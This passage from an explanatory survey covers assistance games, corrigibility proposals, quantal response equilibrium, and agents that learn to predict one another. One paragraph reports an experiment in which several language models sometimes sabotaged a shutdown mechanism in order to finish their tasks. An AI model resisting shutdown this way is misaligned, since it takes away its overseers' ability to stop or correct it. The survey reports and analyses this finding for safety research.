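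If the assistant could tell the human everything it had seen, always waiting would again be optimal. But giving the human only some of the missing information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, this happens when the human sees the full version number instead of just the first digit, although the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

### Real systems

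These results all concern a machine that maximises a human's expected utility and updates its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. Even a machine that did follow a decision rule might not value information. For example, if it gave extra weight to the worst case, it might not ask the human because the answer could be misleading.

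In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down when they moved on to the next one. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over other instructions.

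These results don't refute the theorems, because nobody has shown that the models meet the assumptions. They also don't show why the models resisted. A machine might bypass a switch because it is too sure of its task, because it expects people to make mistakes, or because of an unrelated habit from training. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which makes a small language model choose between continuing and stopping, likewise warns that a preference for continuing doesn't demonstrate a goal of self-preservation.

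A machine can also defer for reasons other than uncertainty about what people want. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the machine learns from its rewards when to ask. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether deference carries over to groups of machines, which can't be inferred from a theorem about one machine.

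Other proposals make the machine obey whether or not it expects to gain by obeying. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference strictly above the task reward, and Benavoli and colleagues propose a similar priority for shutdown instructions. Δ then no longer affects the decision. A cart with this priority would wait even for the supervisor who tosses a coin, losing 1 on average each time, but its obedience would no longer depend on an accurate estimate of β.

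## Agents that predict their predictor

The worker who steps left twice to send the cart away has a policy that depends on the cart's policy. The designer therefore has to look for a pair of policies that are sensible responses to each other.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995 to model players who make errors. In its most common form, the logit equilibrium, each player follows a Boltzmann policy and calculates Q-values from the other players' actual action probabilities. The table shows a game in which Row wants to match Column and Column wants to avoid a match.

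| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | Row 9, Column 0 | Row 0, Column 1 |
| Row plays Down | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 0 |

Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up is worth 9q to Row and Down is worth 1 − q. Left is worth 1 − p to Column and Right is worth p. In the Nash equilibrium both players must be indifferent, which requires q = 0.1 and p = 0.5. The size of Row's prize affects only Column's behaviour. If the prize were 1 instead of 9, Row would still play Up half of the time.

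In the logit equilibrium, the probabilities satisfy two equations:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(10q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p)))

Each equation contains the other player's probability, so we have to solve them together. With β = 1, we can start from q = 0.5 and compute each player's response to the other in turn. Row plays Up 98 per cent of the time, Column responds by playing Left 28 per cent of the time, and Row then plays Up 85 per cent of the time. As we repeat this, the probabilities settle at 89 per cent for Up and 31 per cent for Left.

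| β | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 5 | 70% | 12% |
| 20 | 55% | 10% |
| Infinite (Nash) | 50% | 10% |

Row plays Up half of the time at both extremes of β but much more often in between. When β is moderate, Column doesn't avoid Left as strictly as a perfect player would, so it is worthwhile for Row to try for the payoff of 9. We therefore can't get the logit equilibrium by adding a little noise to the Nash equilibrium. The traveller's dilemma is a more extreme case. Two travellers each claim compensation for lost luggage, and both receive the lower claim, with a bonus for whoever made it and a penalty for the other. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey note in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) that for some sizes of the bonus, the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the range of claims while almost all the probability in the logit equilibrium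 is at the top.

The matching game also shows why a designer can't treat such an opponent as part of the environment. Suppose the designer controls Column and has records of Row playing Up 89 per cent of the time. Always playing Right seems to earn Column 0.89 per round, compared with 0.65 in the logit equilibrium. But once Row notices, Up earns Row nothing, and Row with β = 1 plays it only 27 per cent of the time, so Column earns 0.27. If Row will learn Column's policy whatever it is, Column does best by playing Left about 26 per cent of the time, which earns 0.66.

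### Laboratory evidence

In experiments, payoff changes often greatly affect what people do even when they don't change the Nash prediction. Goeree and colleagues report that QRE can explain these effects, and that it has fitted laboratory data much better than other equilibrium models in auctions, bargaining, voting and coordination games. Colin Camerer and colleagues recommended that it replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark.

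The model has also failed to fit some data. In asymmetric games with two players and two actions, McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found that a single β for both players did not fit, and proposed a separate value for each. In another asymmetric matching game, Goeree and colleagues rejected the version with independent, identically distributed errors and had to add risk aversion.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, question how much evidence a good fit provides. Nash equilibrium is the limit of the logit equilibrium as β grows, so the logit equilibrium with the best β can hardly fit worse than Nash. Their main objection is to the general theory, which allows any error distribution with mean zero. They prove that for any finite game and any choice probabilities above zero, some such distribution makes those probabilities a QRE.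 This holds even if the errors must be independent between actions, or must have the same distribution for every action, but not if both restrictions apply.

An example adapted from Goeree and colleagues shows how easy this is. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 2, and we want a model in which someone takes the worse action 99 per cent of the time. We can assume that the person judges the better action correctly but overrates the worse one by 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and underrates it by 198 in the remaining case. The average error is zero, but in those 99 cases the worse action seems to be worth 3, so the person takes it.

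Goeree and colleagues accept the theorem and reply that QRE therefore needs sensible restrictions. They call a QRE "regular" if it meets four conditions: choice probabilities change continuously with payoffs, every action has positive probability, raising an action's payoff raises its probability, and better actions are more probable than worse ones. The rigged example breaks the last condition.

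That condition gives predictions for the matching game without a formula for the errors. If Row played Up less than half of the time, Left would be Column's better action, so Column would play it more than half of the time. Up would then be Row's better action, so Row would play it more than half of the time, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning shows that in every regular QRE, Row plays Up more than half of the time and Column plays Left between 10 and 50 per cent of the time. This region covers only a fifth of the possible pairs of frequencies, so an experiment could easily refute the theory.

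Haile and colleagues suggest comparing related games, assuming that people's errors have the same distribution in each. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that doesn't assume a particular distribution and applied it to laboratory data. For a player with two actions, the test amounts to checking that an action never becomes less common when its advantage over the other grows.

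QRE also requires each player to have correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action, which is a strong assumption for someone who has just met a new machine. *M Equilibrium*, by Goeree and Louis, relaxes this by allowing wrong beliefs as long as they lead the player to rank their own actions correctly. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, lets players differ in β, and in one version each player underestimates how strongly the others respond to payoffs. The paper connects this version to "cognitive hierarchy" models, in which people assume that others think fewer steps ahead than they do.

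### Humans who teach

People may also predict a machine to help it. In an assistance game, the human may choose an action because of what the machine will infer from it. Researchers call such behaviour "pedagogic", and call a machine "pragmatic" if it accounts for this when interpreting the human's actions.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives the example of a human and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Only the human knows which shape to build. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1, and each wrong one loses 1.

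| Human's block, then robot's | Reward if A is wanted | Reward if B is wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.2 and interprets actions as most inverse reinforcement learning does, as if the human were working alone. A perfectly rational human who wants A places the block at the side. One who wants B can start with either block, and so places it at the side half of the time. If the human chooses the side, Bayes' rule gives

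P(A | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still thinks the human is more likely to want B and puts its block on top. If the human starts on top instead, the robot is certain that they want B. So a human who wants A can't get it. This happens whenever the initial probability of A is below 1/3, and assuming the human is more rational doesn't help.

Now suppose the human knows how the robot reasons and expects it to respond with a Boltzmann policy with β = 1. If the human wants B, the robot will add the wrong block 34 per cent of the time when the human starts at the side, but only 12 per cent of the time when the human starts on top. Starting on top is therefore better for B, although a human working alone would be indifferent. Starting at the side is still better for A. A robot that has worked this out can treat a block at the side as a signal for A. If the human is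 perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of the human's goal after one move.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if the best teaching actions for different goals do not overlap and teaching does not leave the human worse off. A program can check these conditions and find the policies about as quickly as it could plan if it already knew the goal. This is much faster than solving the game as a POMDP, but many tasks don't meet the conditions, such as those where one action is the best signal for several goals.

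The theorem also assumes perfect rationality in the limit. If the teaching human has β = 5, a block at the side raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.71, so the robot builds A. With β = 1, the probability rises only to 0.31, and the robot builds B.

The pragmatic robot can also do worse if the human isn't teaching. A robot that assumes the human is working alone builds the wrong shape whenever the human wants A, which is 20 per cent of the time. If the human acts as if working alone, the pragmatic robot fails whenever they want B and happen to start at the side, which is 40 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are still preferable because they give people more control. The human in this example could learn to start on top when they want B, but could never get the other robot to build A. This argument seems right for someone who will use the robot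 often, and less convincing for someone who will use it once. The two checked the method on the block example, without human participants.

### Learning a convention together

If the same human and assistant interact many times, they can develop a code. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game in which the human has a goal in each round, acts, and then sees the assistant's response. The human's action earns some reward and also gives the assistant information about the goal, but the action that earns the most reward may be a poor signal.

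With ten goals and five actions for each side, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible codes, each a pair of deterministic policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning methods for both sides that eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most experts think are different are in fact the same.

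In their method, the human changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly enough to learn each policy before it changes. The shortfall from the guaranteed share, averaged over T rounds, shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4). If the two sides agree beforehand which sequences of human actions stand for which assistant policies, it shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2). Over 10,000 rounds, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01. The goals may vary from round to round but must not depend on how earlier rounds went. The human also has to follow the prescribed method, so the result shows what two cooperating programs could achieve, not how people behave.

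### The grain of truth

An observer facing an unfamiliar agent has neither an agreed method nor a reliable model of how the agent reasons. The natural approach is to start with a mixture of policies and update it. This works if the mixture contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the agent's true policy a positive probability w, however small.

If the mixture gives the true policy weight w, it gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the true policy gives it. The mixture's total logarithmic loss can therefore exceed that of the true policy by at most −ln w. If w is one in a thousand, the total excess is at most about 6.9, even over an infinite game, so the average excess per step shrinks to zero.

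Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 theorem applies this idea to players who are all learning about each other in a game that repeats forever. Each player knows their own payoffs but need not know the others', sees everyone's actions, and responds optimally to their beliefs about the others' policies. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, then with probability 1 their forecasts become accurate and their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

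The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because each player's true policy is a response to its beliefs about the other. Each player's mixture therefore has to include the best responses to the other's mixture. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that meets the condition, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only policies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", where t may be infinite. The best response to any mixture of these policies has the same form, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

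If the players also consider the policy "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be on the list.

Suppose each player in Matching Pennies believes that the other tosses a coin with some fixed but unknown bias. After ten rounds, A has seen B play Heads six times. If A initially considered all biases equally likely, A now gives Heads a probability of 7/12 in the next round. A wants to match, so A plays Heads for certain. B reasons in the same way and also plays a definite action. In almost every round, then, neither player is tossing a coin as the other believes. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use this case to explain John Nachbar's argument that in such games, it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the players' own best responses.

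### Foster and Young's impossibility theorem

Foster and Young's result doesn't depend on the players' beliefs or on how they learn. In their example, the players of Matching Pennies buy each other ice cream, milkshakes, cola or crisps, depending on which sides the coins show. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize. These payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, once, before the first round.

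The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If A is certain to play Heads and B predicts this, B's best response is Tails. If A predicts that, A should switch to Tails. So if both players predict correctly, at least one of them has to randomise.

But a perfectly rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. In the earlier game, Row is indifferent when Column plays Left with probability 0.1 and the prize is 9. If the prize is worth 9.01 to Row, Up is worth 0.901 and Down 0.9, so Row plays Up every time. After any history, a player has one forecast, and the probability that randomly drawn payoffs produce an exact tie under that forecast is zero. There are only countably many finite histories, so the probability that a tie ever occurs is also zero. So in every round, at least one player is making a bad prediction.

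Foster and Young prove that players can fail to learn to predict each other even when they care about future payoffs. This case is harder to analyse because such players might find predictable patterns of reward and punishment. The theorem covers two-player games that are zero-sum apart from the small random part of the payoffs, and in which every equilibrium of the game without that part gives every action positive probability. The players must discount future payoffs, but the discount can be arbitrarily small, and they may use any learning rule based on observed actions. If the random part is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

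An observer outside the game may do better. Under fictitious play, where each player responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves, the long-run frequencies in Matching Pennies approach those of the Nash equilibrium. The observer could forecast these frequencies well from the log, even though the players keep mispredicting the next move. The cart lacks this advantage because the worker responds to what the cart does.

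The theorem also depends on perfect rationality. If Row has a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 and Column plays Left 31 per cent of the time, raising the prize from 9 to 9.01 changes the probability of Up by only about 0.0003. Row can randomise without being indifferent, so the argument doesn't apply. The theorem also depends on chance drawing the payoffs only once. If a worker's hurry in Harsanyi's trolley game varied from one meeting to the next, the other worker could be uncertain about the next move and still have the right probabilities.

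### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large set of policies that contains the best responses to its own members. Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?" The programs can make random choices and consult the oracle themselves.

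The oracle can avoid paradoxes because it is allowed to answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always says yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always says no, the program always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. But if the oracle says yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 half of the time. The true probability then equals the threshold of one half, so the random answer is allowed.

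The same device produces equilibrium play. Suppose Row and Column are programs that know each other's code and query the oracle to find which of their actions is better. In the matching game, the only consistent answers make Row play Up half the time and Column play Left 10 per cent of the time. With any other probabilities, at least one player would have a strictly better action, and the oracle would have to identify it.

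The set of policies that programs can compute with the oracle includes every ordinary computable policy and an optimal response to a mixture of all the policies in the set. Because we can list the programs one by one, a mixture can give each policy a positive probability. Players who use such a mixture therefore have a grain of truth about each other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so in a known repeated game with computable payoffs, the players' behaviour approaches that of a Nash equilibrium.

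If the players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of Matching Pennies keeps repeating Heads, Heads, Tails while the other always plays Heads. The first wins two rounds out of three and could win them all by always playing Heads. But each player starts out nearly certain that if they depart from their routine, they will never get any reward again, so they never test this belief and never correct it.

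Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling. The player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. This makes the player try actions that its beliefs would otherwise rule out. If all the players in any computable game do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1 over time.

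### Why the results don't contradict each other

Foster and Young let the payoffs be any real numbers in a range, and no program can compute almost all real numbers individually. Wyeth and colleagues allow only games that a program can compute, perhaps with the oracle's help. There are countably many of these, so the probability-zero argument no longer rules out exact ties. The oracle can also create ties. Some programs in the mixture never give an answer, and the oracle sets the probabilities used for them. Wyeth and colleagues argue that this can shift a player's beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

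According to Nachbar's theorem, a set of policies can't have all of several properties at once in games like Matching Pennies. Players must be able to learn to predict any policy in the set. The set must contain nearly optimal responses, and for each policy it contains, it must also contain simple variations, such as the same policy with the names of the actions swapped. Finally, for every stochastic policy in the set, the set must also contain a deterministic policy that only takes actions whose probability under the stochastic policy is above some minimum. The reflective-oracle set lacks this last property because some of its policies get their randomness from the oracle, and no deterministic policy in the set meets the condition for them.

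These positive results have limited practical use. No program can fully compute a reflective oracle. At best, a program can print successive approximations that converge to the right answers, but there is no way to tell how close each one is. Learning can also be very slow. A common choice of prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit in its description, so a policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe starts with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound on the total excess loss is then 693 instead of 6.9, so the excess could average 0.1 for almost 7,000 steps.

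The players must also use the same oracle. Where a game has several equilibria, the oracle's answers in effect determine which one everybody plays. Two workers in a narrow aisle who consulted different oracles could each expect the other to give way. Wyeth and colleagues concede that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for an agent predicting itself.

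### Agents that predict themselves

Most of these models treat an agent as choosing its policy from outside the world it predicts. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. The agent's actions are then evidence about others that may reason the same way, such as copies of the same AI model.

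In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets 0. If the agent thinks that its copy will make the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is, then

expected reward if I cooperate = 3r

expected reward if I defect = 5(1 − r) + r = 5 − 4r

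Cooperating has the higher expected reward when r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. When the other player is an exact copy of the agent, r is 1, so the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. In the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, both players defect because each takes the other's action as fixed.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether the agent *should* reason this way. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world, so it should cooperate. Under causal decision theory, only the action's effects count, and the agent should defect because its choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they predict.

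They prove that if such agents have a grain of truth, their play approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. They use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition. These agents give simpler universes a higher prior probability, and a universe is simpler to describe if its agents share some of their code, so the agents start out expecting others to resemble them to some degree.

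The word "subjective" matters because an agent that always cooperates learns how often others cooperate when it does, but not what they would have done if it had defected. It may overestimate how closely it resembles a player who cooperates with everybody, and nothing it observes will correct the mistake. A designer who controls a fleet of carts can avoid some of this uncertainty by knowing which carts run the same program. But neither the designer nor the carts can be as sure how closely a worker's reasoning resembles that program.
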